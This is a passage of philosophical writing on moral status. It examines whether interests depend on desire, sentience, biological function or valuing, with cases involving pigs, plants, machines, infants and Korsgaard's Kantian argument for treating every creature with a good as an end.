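The philosopher Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, distinguished preference interests from welfare interests. An animal has a preference interest in what it wants or likes, and a welfare interest in what would make its life go better. A dog may have a preference interest in staying at home and a welfare interest in seeing the vet. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (2004), Regan connected the two by saying that an animal's welfare depends on satisfying the preferences it is in the animal's interest to satisfy.

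Regan's theory gives rights to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with a continuing mental life that can go well or badly for it. *Animal Ethics (Regan)* (2010) quotes his fuller definition from 1983, which includes both kinds of interest, along with beliefs, memory, emotions and a sense of the future. Regan applies the term to mentally normal mammals at least a year old. He chose this cutoff to avoid arguments about borderline cases, and thought that birds, and perhaps fish, also qualified.

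Everyone in this debate agrees that a maple takes no interest in rain, but they disagree about whether rain can still be in its interest. Feinberg thinks it cannot, because the maple never takes an interest in anything. Defenders of plants reply that treating an infected tooth is in a dog's interest even though the dog knows nothing about infections. But the tooth hurts, and the dog does not want to be in pain, so its welfare interest is connected to something it cares about, even though it does not know of the connection. The maple cares about nothing, so its interest in rain would need some other basis.

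Even if interests require a mind, events that a being never experiences may still affect its interests. Feinberg imagines someone spreading lies about him in a distant part of the country. He never finds out and loses no income, yet he thinks the lies harm him because he has an interest in his reputation as well as in his feelings. Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, describes two men whose lives feel exactly the same, though one has a faithful wife and the other's wife is having an affair he will never discover. The first man seems to have the better life. Theories that define welfare as getting what one wants explain this easily, since the second man presumably wants his wife to be faithful. Both examples involve someone who can care about honesty or reputation, so they don't support the idea that a being with no mind could have interests.

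### Sentience and equal consideration

Singer bases interests on feeling rather than belief, arguing that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. A stone has none because nothing we do to it can affect its welfare, while a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it would suffer. The view that all and only sentient beings deserve moral concern is called sentientism. Godfrey-Smith (2023) observes in *Boundaries of Consideration* that anyone who holds this view has a strong reason to find out whether insects are sentient.

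Basl makes the requirement more precise by arguing that a being's attitudes towards what it experiences give it interests. He imagines a being that has the sensation we call pain but cannot mind it. Causing the sensation would not harm this being. He thinks that newborns do have such attitudes, since they dislike pain. His view agrees with sentientism, because a sensation nobody minds does not feel bad.

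Singer combines this account with the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which we should give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. A calculation with invented numbers shows how applying the principle can lead to very different treatment for beings whose interests differ.

Suppose Ann and a pig both have burns, each of which will cause 10 units of suffering, and a vet has a single dose of painkiller. The principle of equal consideration of interests gives the vet no reason to favour Ann, because 10 units count as 10 whoever suffers them. If the pig's burn is worse and will cause it 30 units, the pig should get the dose. A vet who counted only a tenth of the pig's suffering, because it is a pig, would compare 3 with 10 and treat Ann. Singer calls such discounting speciesism and compares it with racism.

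The same burn might also cause Ann and the pig different amounts of suffering. If Ann lies awake dreading an operation, she may suffer 15 units and the pig 10, and the dose should go to her. In another case the pig might suffer more, because nobody can explain to it that the pain will soon stop. In both cases, the vet compares the suffering and gives neither species extra weight.

Suppose that Ann and the pig are trapped in a burning barn and a rescuer can save only one. If saved, Ann would live 40 more years with 100 units of welfare in each, and the pig would live 10 more years with 20 units in each. Ann therefore stands to lose 4,000 units and the pig 200. Even counting every unit equally, the rescuer has 20 times as much reason to save Ann, and should do so. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum explain why the losses might differ so much. A simple animal may have interests in pleasant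 experiences and in avoiding unpleasant ones, but little else, while a person also has relationships, unfinished projects and values to live by.

The calculation also has less welcome results. If the human in the barn had an impairment that left her with a future worth only 200 units, her loss would be no greater than the pig's. And if there were 21 pigs on the other side of the barn, they would lose 4,200 units in total, so someone who simply adds up losses would leave Ann to die. Equal consideration does not require us to add up losses this way. The rights that DeGrazia and Millum give to persons would forbid killing Ann to save the pigs, but it is less clear that those rights determine whom a rescuer should save from a fire.

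Regan rejects adding up benefits and harms across individuals. He thinks that all subjects-of-a-life have equal value in themselves, regardless of how good their lives are, and that benefits to many cannot justify deliberately harming one. Even so, he would let people in an overloaded lifeboat throw a dog overboard to save a human, because he thinks the dog would lose less by dying.

### Living things without minds

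Singer's critics ask why only beings that can feel should have interests. Moore (2023), in *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?*, complains that Singer hardly defends this limit, even in the new edition of his book on animals. Aristotle thought that every living thing does well by fulfilling its nature, and Moore finds it obvious that sunlight is good for a plant and that a hot, dry place is bad for a mushroom. If these are interests, the principle of equal consideration seems to apply to them too, and ignoring them would be as arbitrary as the speciesism Singer condemns. Singer could reply that a mushroom's need for damp is not similar to a pig's interest in avoiding pain, so the principle does not require counting them equally, but he would still have to explain why the mushroom's need should not count at all.

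Kenneth Goodpaster gave the best-known early version of this challenge in 1978, arguing that being alive is enough to deserve moral consideration. He pointed out that the capacity to feel probably evolved because it helped animals avoid threats to their lives, and took this to suggest that feeling is less important than the life it protects. But a capacity can matter for reasons unrelated to why it evolved. Parental love may have evolved because it helped children survive, but few parents think it matters only for that reason.

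Paul Taylor described every organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning a unified system whose activities aim at its own survival and reproduction. On his view, we can work out what would be good or bad for an oak by understanding its activities, even though the oak is unaware of them. Gary Varner argued that organisms have interests in meeting their biological needs as well as in getting what they want. Sailors needed vitamin C to avoid scurvy long before anyone knew the vitamin existed. Getting it was in their interest, so a being can have an interest in something it does not want.

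The example of the sailors proves less than Varner needs. None of them wanted vitamin C as such, but they all wanted to keep their teeth and stay alive, and vitamin C was a means to both. Feinberg can therefore explain their interest in vitamin C by what they wanted, which he could not do for a tree.

Feinberg distinguishes two senses of "need" to explain why we say that trees need things. In the first sense, a thing needs whatever it requires to work or to reach a goal, as a car needs oil. In the second, a being needs something if it would be worse off without it. A car without oil will break down, but this is no misfortune for the car, and Feinberg thinks trees need water only in the first sense. He also notes that we often say a plant is "flourishing" when it does what we want. Gardeners, for example, pinch off dead flowers before the seeds form, which frustrates the plant's tendency to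 reproduce, and then say the plant is flourishing because it blooms again.

The gardening example shows that human wishes influence some of our talk about plants, but those wishes cannot explain all of it. As Basl points out, we buy weed killer because it is bad for weeds, and conditions that suit a deadly bacterium are not good for us. Basl adds that how we talk is only a starting point, since it may not show what interests really are.

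Richard Yetter Chappell, replying to Moore, offered a different test. We can imagine being a pig on a factory farm and judge how bad it would be, but we cannot imagine being a mushroom, because there is nothing it is like to be one. Moore answered that a being's welfare should not depend on what we can imagine, and that we may be unable to imagine being a bat either. He is right about imagination, but if bats have experiences, they have a point of view whether or not we can imagine it, and this may be all Chappell's argument needs.

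### Whether machines would have interests too

People who believe that plants have interests need to show that those interests are not just human wishes projected onto plants. The most promising way appeals to biological functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and so explains why animals have hearts. Natural selection gives a maple's leaves and roots functions in the same way, without any designer. On this view, water is good for a maple because it helps the tree's parts do what they evolved to do, and acid is bad for it because it stops them.

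Basl argues that this account includes more than its supporters want. He calls interests of this kind "teleo interests", after the Greek word for an end or purpose, and his argument runs as follows:

1. If organisms without minds have interests, it is because their parts work towards ends, such as growth and survival.
2. The parts of a machine also work towards ends, which its designers gave them.
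3. No difference between the two kinds of ends explains why one would give rise to interests and the other would not.

Basl concludes that if mindless organisms have such interests, machines and other artefacts have them too. He does not claim that either trees or toasters actually have interests. Frederik Kaufman had argued in 1994 that if trees have interests, so do machines. According to Attfield's *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* (1995), Kaufman concluded that only beings capable of preferences have interests.

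Goodpaster, Taylor and Varner all denied that artefacts have a welfare, and the usual reason is that a machine's ends belong to the people who made it. Basl finds two ideas in this objection. The first is that machines exist only because we have a use for them. But crops exist for our use too, and a drought is still bad for a field of corn after the farmer has abandoned it. The second is that we cannot explain a machine's ends without mentioning its designer's intentions. Basl replies that a parent's intentions may explain why a child wants a certain career, yet the child's interest in promotion is her own. That comparison is weak because the child has a mind that can make an ambition her own. Crops are a better example. Farmers' intentions partly explain why modern crops grow as they do, yet people who think wild grasses have interests rarely think wheat has none.

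Defenders of plants therefore have to accept that artefacts have interests, find a difference between plants and artefacts that premise 3 leaves out, or concede that such interests do not matter morally.

Basl accepts the result for the sake of argument and tries to show that it makes no practical difference, because a being's psychological interests take priority over its teleo interests. A man who has a vasectomy prevents part of his body from doing what it evolved to do, but he does nothing wrong if he does not want children. Basl also thinks biologists could permissibly grow and then destroy a million trees to learn about the origins of plant life, provided nobody else suffered, in which case even a million sets of teleo interests do not outweigh scientific curiosity. He admits that this example will not persuade anyone who already thinks the trees matter more than the knowledge.

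His examples show at most that teleo interests have very little weight, and they are compatible with no weight at all. To find out which is true, we need a case where nothing weighs against those interests. In 1973 Richard Routley imagined the last person alive destroying every living thing he can for no reason. Many people feel that this would be wrong. Far fewer would feel the same if he smashed a working toaster, although the functional account gives the toaster interests too. People may object to the destruction of living things because they see them as beautiful or valuable, without considering the interests of the living things themselves.

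Attfield argues that living things have a good of their own and artefacts do not. He bases the difference on health, and holds that the capacity to be healthy is enough for having interests. An oak with a fungal disease is ill, whereas we call a car with a cracked cylinder ill only as a joke. But if being healthy just means that one's parts are performing their functions, a car in good order is healthy too. If it means more than that, Attfield has to say what else it involves and why that matters when nobody experiences it.

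Moore appeals instead to our kinship with other living things. He argues that we know food is good for us apart from any pleasure it brings, and that we can infer nutrients are good for plants too, because plants are related to us and take in nutrients as we do. A robot that recharges itself every night has no such kinship with us. The argument is weakest in its claim about humans, because food keeps us alive to do things we care about, so its benefit may depend on our having minds even when we do not enjoy eating. One test is whether food still benefits a patient who has permanently lost all awareness. Feinberg would say that it does not. Anyone who agrees has no reason to infer from the human case that nutrients are good for plants.

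Another possible difference is history, since evolution shaped organisms while people designed machines. But suppose that an accident assembled an exact copy of a healthy maple from loose molecules. If a tree's functions depend entirely on natural selection, the copy's leaves would have no function, and acid would be bad for the original but not for the copy, which few people who care about trees would accept.

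The remaining choice is to deny that these interests matter morally. Basl mentions, but does not adopt, a view on which water is good for a maple only relative to the end of growing, and that kind of goodness has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Cutting a wire is bad for a time bomb in the same sense, since it stops the bomb from doing what it is for. A bomb-disposal officer has no reason to regret that for the bomb's sake, not even one outweighed by other people's safety. If that is right, having ends is not enough to make something matter, and defenders of plants have to point to something else about a maple. The differences proposed so far either apply to machines too or depend on assuming that life without a mind can go well or badly for the thing that lives it.

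### Whether material could prevent a being from having interests

On Feinberg's account, a being's material could prevent it from having interests only by preventing it from having desires and the beliefs they involve. Ann's artificial counterpart hopes and plans exactly as Ann does, so she has interests. On Singer's account, material could make a difference only by preventing sentience. If Bea is right that silicon cannot support experience, no silicon machine has interests on this account, however well it imitates someone who does. For Feinberg the consequences of Bea's view are less certain, because it is disputed whether a being could have desires without experiences. (Erica Neely argues that a machine could have interests even if it could not feel pain.)

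The biological accounts give material no larger role. Goodpaster and Taylor require a being to be alive, but being alive depends on activities such as growth and self-repair, which an organism made of unfamiliar chemicals could carry out. Attfield's criterion, the capacity for health, does not depend on any particular material either. If the functional account is correct and Basl is right about where it leads, no material rules out interests, since designers can give a purpose to parts made of steel, wood or plastic.

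On the functional account, the anencephalic infant would also have interests, because her heart and lungs have functions even though she will never have an experience. But a maple would have interests on the same basis, so the account cannot explain why anyone should protect her more strongly than a tree. The account doesn't help Carl either. He grants that Ann's counterpart has Ann's mind, so Feinberg, Singer and Attfield would all say that the counterpart has interests. To deny the counterpart moral status, Carl has to hold that a being can have interests as rich as Ann's and still not matter for its own sake.

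## Wanting, caring and valuing as grounds of status

A pig wants food and dislikes pain, so it has interests on both Feinberg's account and Singer's. Ann has interests too, but most people think she has full moral status and the pig does not. Philosophers who reject biological explanations of this difference often try to explain it by capacities Ann has beyond wanting. She cares about her friends, and she thinks some things she wants are worth having and others are not. If either capacity raises her status, it raises her artificial counterpart's equally, because the counterpart has the same mind.

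### Wanting something and valuing it

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player wants this even though he sees nothing good in it, not even a slight good outweighed by the drawbacks.

The same desire can come from a person's values or from another source. Two patients may both want to eat, one because she is hungry and the other because she thinks eating will help her recover. Hunger arises and persists whatever a person thinks of eating. For Watson, people's values are the principles and aims they would, when calm and honest with themselves, defend as making up a good life. He admits that few people have a complete plan for such a life, but most have some long-term aims they are willing to defend. Guilt is an unreliable sign of what someone values. A woman who grew up believing divorce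 is always wrong may still recoil from it after deciding that nothing justifies staying in her marriage.

Harry Frankfurt explained such conflicts through desires about desires (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). He imagines two men addicted to the same drug. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain from taking it, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls this third desire, about which desire to act on, a second-order volition. If the unwilling addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire of his own, but he can still say that it moved him against his will. The other addict may also have conflicting desires, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers which desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and thinks that all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children are wantons too.

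Watson objects that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. The unwilling addict has a craving, a wish to resist it and a wish for his resistance to succeed, and it is not obvious why this last wish is more his own than the craving. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself so decisively to one desire that no further question arises. Watson replies that the commitment then explains what the second-order desire was supposed to explain. On his view, the addict wants his resistance to succeed because he first judges that a life without the drug is better.

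Caring seems to require more than wanting but less than Watson's kind of judgement. In later work, Frankfurt described caring partly as wanting one's desire to last. A father who cares about his daughter wants her to be well and would be troubled to find this desire fading, but he may never have asked himself whether she is worth caring about.

Both of Frankfurt's addicts suffer when they cannot get the drug, and there is reason to relieve each of them for his own sake. A doctor can also side with the unwilling addict against his craving, but cannot do this for the wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires wins. This difference affects how the doctor should treat them, but it doesn't show that the unwilling addict has a higher moral status. Frankfurt and Watson were writing about free will and made no such claim. Frankfurt says that only beings with second-order volitions are persons,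 but he is describing the structure of their wills, not their rights. A further argument is needed to show that any of these capacities confers moral status.

### Wanting to go on living

Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, offers such an argument for one part of full moral status, the right to life. He begins from the idea that rights depend on desires. If Ann asks a neighbour to burn some letters that belong to her, the neighbour does not violate her right to them by doing so. Tooley concludes that a being has a right to something, roughly, if it has experiences, is capable of desiring that thing, and others would have an obligation not to deprive it of the thing if it did desire it. The argument then has three premises:

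1. A being can have a right to something only if it can desire that thing.
2. A right to life is a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences.
3. A being can desire this only if it has the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences.

So a being without this concept has no right to life, a result Tooley thinks fits our convictions about kittens. Most adults would rather be tortured for an hour than killed, so killing an adult seems worse than torturing one. But he thinks torturing a newborn kitten for an hour is seriously wrong and killing it is not, because a kitten can want its pain to stop but cannot want to be alive next year.

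Newborn babies do not seem to have the concept either, so Tooley concludes that they have no right to life, while adult cats, dogs and polar bears may have that right. His conclusion about babies is tentative, since research on the developing brain could change it. He also revises premise 1 to protect people who are temporarily unconscious or have been conditioned not to want what they have a right to.

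Even so, the example of Ann's letters only weakly supports premise 1. It shows that someone with a right can release others from an obligation, but not that the obligation depended on her being able to want the letters. A baby cannot want the money in its trust fund, because it has no idea what money is, yet a trustee who steals the money violates the baby's rights. Tooley could reply that the theft wrongs the older child who will want the money, and that a baby who dies never becomes an older child who wants to have lived. But he would then need to explain why future desires count if they will exist but not if the act itself prevents them from existing.

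Premise 3 may also be too strict. A two-year-old who wants avocado tomorrow can get what she wants only if she is alive tomorrow, even if she has never thought of herself as a continuing subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boonin holds that having such desires, together with a future like ours, is sufficient for full moral status.

### Why caring or valuing might raise status

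Agnieszka Jaworska argues that the capacity to care, and not merely to desire, is sufficient for full moral status, though perhaps not necessary. For example, a four-year-old boy whose grandmother is sick may be frightened when she goes to hospital, cheer up when she comes home and save her a piece of cake. His feelings depend on how she is doing, which gives him a stake in her life that a pig does not have in the food it wants. He can have these feelings without judging that anything is valuable.

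It is hard to explain why having such a stake should bring the strong protections of full moral status. The stake gives the boy more to lose than the pig, but someone who gives them the same status can already count his greater loss. Some dogs may also care, such as one that stays beside its injured owner and stops eating when he dies. If caring is sufficient for full moral status, any dogs that do care have it too. Jaworska could accept this, but most people would not.

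Sarah Buss bases status on the capacity to appreciate what is valuable. She argues that works of art, beautiful landscapes and animal species deserve appreciation, which only a being that can recognise their value can give. Valuers are therefore instruments of a very special kind, and she thinks we should treat them with admiration and deference. One objection, made in the encyclopedia, is that we do not usually regard an instrument as highly as what it is for. An astronomer may be in awe of a galaxy but not of her telescope, which she would gladly exchange for a better one. Another problem is that if Ann matters because she gives paintings their due, we seem to have reason to protect her for the sake of the paintings, whereas moral status requires a reason to protect her for her own sake.

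Nandi Theunissen avoids this problem by looking at what valuing does for the valuer. On her view, whatever is genuinely good for human beings gives us reasons to act, and the capacity to value is good for human beings whether or not they think so. For example, a woman who can value music and friendship has a better life because of it. But clover is good for rabbits, and Theunissen has to explain why being good for a human creates a kind of value that being good for a rabbit does not. She cannot answer that humans have a higher moral status, because that is what she set out to explain. If she says instead that there are reasons to promote what is good for any creature, then the capacity to value shows that humans have more to gain and lose than rabbits, but not that they have a higher status. (Christine Korsgaard's argument that anyone who values anything must also value valuers does not depend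 on what valuing is good for.)

### Whether pain can matter when the creature in pain does not

These proposals add something to the ability to feel and want. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, instead imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears, so nothing connects its mind at one moment with its mind at any other. He calls it an unconnected individual. Some simple animals may be like this, but his argument requires only that such a creature is possible.

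McMahan thinks that the creature's pain is bad and that we have a reason to stop the pain. But he thinks it makes no difference whether the creature lives for another pleasant hour or dies painlessly while an exactly similar creature comes into existence and enjoys the hour instead. Because the creature is replaceable in this way, he concludes that it does not itself matter and is little more than the place where some pleasures and pains occur.

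McMahan therefore says that the creature has "moral standing" but not "moral status", a term he reserves for individuals who themselves matter. His view does give the creature moral status on the usual, broader definition, because he accepts that we should stop its pain for its own sake. But he thinks "for its own sake" adds almost nothing here to the claim that the pain is bad.

McMahan treats persons differently because he thinks we owe them a respect that does not depend on their welfare. If a woman wants to live even though she understands that the rest of her life will contain far more bad than good, killing her painlessly might not harm her, but McMahan thinks it would wrong her.

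His example is more convincing about death than about pain. A creature that cannot look forward to anything has no stake in surviving, so plausibly an equally happy successor would be just as good. But when the creature is in pain, it is the one that suffers, even if another could take its place. McMahan also says that the creature experiences its pain as aversive, and it is hard to see how it could mind a pain without in some sense wanting it to stop. So perhaps it does have a desire, though one that lasts no longer than the pain. If it is still replaceable, momentary desires are not enough to make an individual matter in McMahan's sense, and the creature fails to matter in that sense because nothing connects its life from one time to another. Adult mammals have memories, beliefs and desires that do connect their lives in this way, so McMahan thinks they matter in themselves. Watson thinks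 animals have no values, so if both are right, a being can matter in itself without valuing anything.

McMahan also considers whether pain matters more when it happens to someone with a higher status. Suppose that an unconnected individual will suffer 100 units of pain and Ann 90, and that we can help only one of them. If only the amount of pain counts, we should help the unconnected individual. If Ann's status doubles the strength of the reason to help her, her pain counts as 180 units, and we should help her instead. Giving her pain this extra weight conflicts with the equal consideration of interests that DeGrazia and Singer defend.

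McMahan has some sympathy with them. Remembering the pain of kidney stones, he imagines a stranger who could relieve either his pain or a dog's equally bad pain, and tosses a coin to decide. He doubts that, if the dog won, he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status. He still leans towards the view that an animal's pain matters somewhat less, because he thinks status affects how wrong it is to kill and sees no fundamental difference between reasons not to kill and reasons not to cause suffering. But he is uncomfortable with this conclusion and says much remains to be understood.

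### Whether better valuers have higher status

In a case described by McMahan, a 20-year-old woman will die unless she receives an organ within twelve hours. Surgeons could get it by killing a young pig that would otherwise live for ten more years, or a dying man who has a few days left and has refused to give it. The pig has more good life to lose, and the man's organ is slightly more likely to work, but McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig. He concludes that the man has a higher moral status. Someone might say instead that the man's refusal gives him a right that the pig cannot have. This is a rival explanation only if having additional rights of this kind is different from having a higher moral status, and DeGrazia has argued that it is not.

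Scalar views hold that if a mental capacity can raise a being's status, having more of that capacity raises it further. Richard Arneson compares an ordinary adult with a being that can set only a few goals in its life and choose among two or three simple alternatives. If the ability to set goals gives people their status, it is hard to see why having so much more of it should make no difference. McMahan's version, which he calls gradualism, also appeals to the way minds develop. Each of us once had a simpler mind than any normal adult mammal and changed by small steps, as our ancestors did during evolution. It is hard to believe that a child has an animal's status one week and a person's the next.

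If moral status rises with the capacity to value, and Ann has more of that capacity than her brother, then she has a stronger right not to be killed than he does. McMahan acknowledges that such fully gradualist views conflict with the ideal of human equality, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

On threshold views, differences in capacity above a certain minimum do not affect moral status, which protects equality. But a being that can value one thing on rare occasions may be very like a being that can only want things, yet the first would have full moral status and the second much less, or none. Defenders can reply that being able to value even one thing is an important achievement. They can also give intermediate degrees of status to beings that feel pain or emotion, to make the difference at the threshold smaller. However, the more degrees they add, the more their view resembles a scalar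 one.

A threshold is easier to defend for some capacities than for others. If valuers matter because they give valuable things the response they deserve, as Buss thinks, then a woman who appreciates painting, music and wildlife does more of this than one who appreciates only wildlife, and it seems she should have higher status. A threshold fits Tooley's view better, because a dull man may want to go on living as much as a brilliant one does, and nothing in Tooley's argument gives the brilliant man a stronger right to life.

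### Infants and people with severe cognitive impairments

Accounts based on caring or valuing face the familiar problem of newborn babies and people with severe cognitive impairments, who may be able to do neither. Accounts that offer only a sufficient condition, like Jaworska's, do not deny these people full moral status, but they don't explain why they have it. As far as such accounts go, a baby might have the same status as a dog. (The argument from species overlap uses the same comparison to raise the status of animals.)

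One reply is that babies have full moral status because they have the potential to value. Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders of the reply point out that we give musical children extra lessons, and that we would wrong children by not preparing them to vote. These examples show that a child's potential affects what treatment is good for her. Someone who gives a child and a dog equal status can accept this, since the child has an interest in education that the dog lacks.

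Basing moral status on potential may also include too many beings. Don Marquis argues that killing is wrong because it takes away a future like ours, and most early fetuses have such a future. Peter McInerney replies that a fetus has too little psychological connection to the later person for losing that future to be a serious loss to it. McMahan makes a similar point about unconnected individuals, and thinks a fetus that has only just become conscious may be one for a time. People with permanent impairments lack this potential. Some of them could once think in sophisticated ways, and perhaps that past still counts toward their status, though according to the encyclopedia it is unclear how to defend this idea. It also could not protect anyone who never had those abilities.

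More people have moral status if it depends on caring than if it depends on evaluative judgement. A toddler may care about her brother before she can judge that anything is good, and a man with dementia may still care about his wife when he can no longer defend any view of how to live. Many people with serious cognitive impairments care deeply about others. But a week-old baby does not, and perhaps some people with the most severe impairments do not either.

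In 2014, Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum proposed a way to include them. Someone learning the piano starts by reading a few notes and slowly pressing the keys. Jaworska and Tannenbaum call this an incomplete realisation of playing, rather than bad playing, because the learner's aim of mastering the instrument guides what she does. In a baby's case, the guiding aim can belong to someone else. When a father smiles and his baby smiles back, the baby is following a simple rule. If the father is trying to raise a child who can reason, this exchange of smiles is an incomplete realisation of reasoning, provided that his aim is reasonable and the exchange is a feasible way of pursuing it. On their view, a baby that can take part in such an exchange has a higher status than a dog with similar mental abilities.

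The account has to change slightly for a child who will never be able to reason, since her father cannot reasonably aim for her to do so. But Jaworska and Tannenbaum think that caring for a child involves wanting her to flourish, and that a human being's flourishing includes developing sophisticated abilities. Her father can therefore use that ideal of flourishing as a standard for choosing the next best aim, and her games can help to achieve it. A dog can flourish fully without reasoning, so its owner has no such standard.

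On this account, the child's status gives reasons to everyone, not just to her father. The relevant capacity is hers even though she needs someone else to use it, just as a squash player has the ability to play a match but needs an opponent. The account does not extend this status to anencephalic infants, who lack the capacity. It also leaves open whether babies have full moral status or only a higher status than dogs.

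Its main weakness is that it depends heavily on what counts as flourishing. Suppose an impaired superchimp and an ordinary chimpanzee have the same mental abilities and play the same smiling game with their keepers. If a superchimp's flourishing includes reasoning, its keeper has a standard that the chimpanzee's keeper lacks, and only the superchimp's game can be an incomplete realisation of reasoning. Jaworska and Tannenbaum could say that the two animals therefore have different capacities, but the difference would come from the kind of animal each one is. Their account would then face the same objection as accounts based on species membership.

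## The argument that valuing anything commits us to valuing valuers

Accounts that base moral status on caring or valuing start from the claim that this capacity matters, which anyone unmoved by the capacity can reject. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to make her argument harder to reject by starting from the fact that everyone chooses and pursues things. She argues that doing so already commits us to treating others as mattering for their own sakes. If she is right, anyone who denies that others matter contradicts something they accept whenever they act.

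Korsgaard has defended two versions of the argument. In the earlier one, she concludes that we must value every being capable of rational choice, and in the later one she extends this to every animal for whom life can go well or badly.

### From chosen ends to the power to choose

Kant held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to decide rationally what to pursue, so his reasoning applies to Ann's artificial counterpart and the ordinary Martians as much as to Ann. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) says that to treat people merely as means is to use them in ways they could not possibly consent to. For example, a lender cannot consent to being deceived by a false promise of repayment, because the deception works only if she does not know about it.

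Korsgaard first published her argument for Kant's rule in 1986 and developed it in a book of 1996. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates it, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A rational agent cannot decide to pursue an end unless she takes it to be good.
2. Most of the things people pursue are not good in themselves. People pursue them because they want them.
3. So when an agent takes such a thing to be good, she must suppose that her rational choice makes it good.
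4. In supposing this, she treats her power of rational choice as valuable in itself.
5. Every other rational being has the same power.

It follows that she must treat every rational being as an end.

Suppose Ann decides to learn the cello. On this view, playing the cello has no value apart from anyone's interest in it, so something else must make it good. Ann's wanting to play is not enough, since a man with gout may want a rich dinner that will keep him in bed for a week. Her happiness might make it good, but Kant thought that even happiness is good only on a condition, because we do not think it good that a cruel man should flourish. Each answer depends on a further condition, and Korsgaard thinks the series ends only at Ann's capacity for rational choice, which makes other things good without needing anything else to make it good. Philosophers call this a regress argument because it works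 backwards from one condition to the next.

Scholars dispute whether Kant himself argued this way, though the argument could be sound even if he didn't. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, reads the passage Korsgaard relies on as a survey of candidates for something that is an end for everyone, not as a regress. He also denies that Kant thought people were special because they confer value on what they choose.

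### Two ways of being an end

Kant did not think animals were ends in themselves. In one essay he imagined the first human telling a sheep that nature had given it a skin for his use, not for the sheep's. Yet he condemned people who shoot their horses and dogs once the animals are no longer useful. In his lectures he told students how Leibniz had carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it. Kant thought we owe such kindness to ourselves, not to the animals. In his view, a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that individual's will, and animals cannot take part in making moral laws.

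Korsgaard agrees that only rational beings can make moral laws, but she points out that a law can protect beings who had no part in making it. Suppose that only men can vote, and that they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone. A woman could not have voted for the law, but she can hold a man to it if he tries to silence her. Similarly, animals cannot make moral laws, but the laws that rational beings make may still cover them.

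Someone can therefore be an end in herself in two senses. In the active sense, she can make laws for herself and others through her choices. In the passive sense, her good is worth pursuing, and others must treat it that way. A dog cannot be an end in the active sense, but nothing so far rules out its being one in the passive sense. Korsgaard thinks Kant missed this because he did not distinguish the two senses. Being rational enables people to demand protection from torture, but they object largely to the pain, which would be bad for them even if they could not reason.

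### Good for someone

In the book that followed the lecture, also called *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard adds a general claim about value. Her *Précis of fellow creatures* describes goodness and importance as "tethered", meaning that everything good is good for someone and everything important is important to someone. She concludes that we cannot sensibly ask whether people matter more than pigs, because a person's life matters to that person and a pig's life matters to the pig, and there is no further point of view from which to rank them.

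Korsgaard applies the same idea to John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig. Mill thought so because humans can enjoy higher pleasures such as poetry. Korsgaard asks for whom it is better. Pigs love rooting in straw, but people who don't want to are missing nothing. Likewise, poetry would not be good for a pig, so a life without it is no worse for the pig.

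Tethering also prevents us from adding up losses across individuals. In the burning barn, the 21 pigs together stood to lose slightly more than Ann. On Korsgaard's view, that combined loss is not bad for any individual, so it gives the rescuer no reason to let Ann die. But tethering makes the choice between Ann and a single pig harder to explain. Most people would save Ann because she has more to lose, and comparing her loss with the pig's seems to require a point of view that belongs to neither. Korsgaard would have to show how a rescuer can compare the two losses without ranking the two creatures.

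The claim that good is always good for someone leaves open who can have a good. Korsgaard's answer starts from Aristotle's idea that a thing is matter arranged so that it can do something. A car is arranged to serve our purposes, so damage to it is really bad for us. A living thing is arranged to keep itself going and reproduce, so a drought interferes with what a plant does for itself. In Korsgaard's view, the plant therefore has a good in a deeper sense than the car does.

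An animal has a good in a still deeper sense, because it perceives its surroundings and acts on what it perceives. It generally finds what is good for it attractive and what is bad for it unpleasant, so its own good becomes the aim of its actions. Korsgaard therefore says that an animal matters to itself, meaning that it experiences and pursues what is good from its point of view. This doesn't require it to be selfish or to have opinions about itself. A bird that wears itself out feeding its chicks still matters to itself. Something can also be good for an animal that doesn't welcome it, as long as the animal can appreciate the result, as the dog with the infected tooth can after seeing the vet.

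The argument excludes plants because we do not think of them as perceiving or pursuing their good. In 2004 Korsgaard was not firm about this exclusion. She thought that a plant's response to light differs only gradually from an animal's perception. In a note she admitted she was tempted to extend concern to plants, since a drooping plant seems to give us a reason to water it, and she said that even duties to machines would not strike her as an absurd conclusion. Basl's argument that machines have interests if plants do would therefore trouble her less than it troubles Taylor. In her later account she is stricter, saying that only beings with conscious selves have a final good, meaning a good that can serve as the end of action.

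On this account, it does not matter whether a creature is made of flesh. Ann's counterpart feels pain, enjoys music and tries to stay alive, so it seems things can be good or bad for her. Korsgaard connects a creature's good with its functioning as a living thing, which raises the question of whether a conscious being that does nothing to maintain itself has a good. But if such a being could suffer, it would be hard to deny that the suffering was bad from its point of view.

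With these claims in place, we can state the later version in the first person:

1. When I choose to pursue what is good for me, I treat it as good absolutely.
2. Everything good is good for some creature, so I cannot be responding to a value that the thing has by itself.
3. I therefore treat my good as good absolutely because I am a creature for whom things can be good or bad. In doing so, I treat myself as an end.
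4. The other animals are also creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
5. If this is why I treat my own good as good absolutely, consistency requires me to treat theirs in the same way.

So I must treat every creature for whom things can be good or bad as an end.

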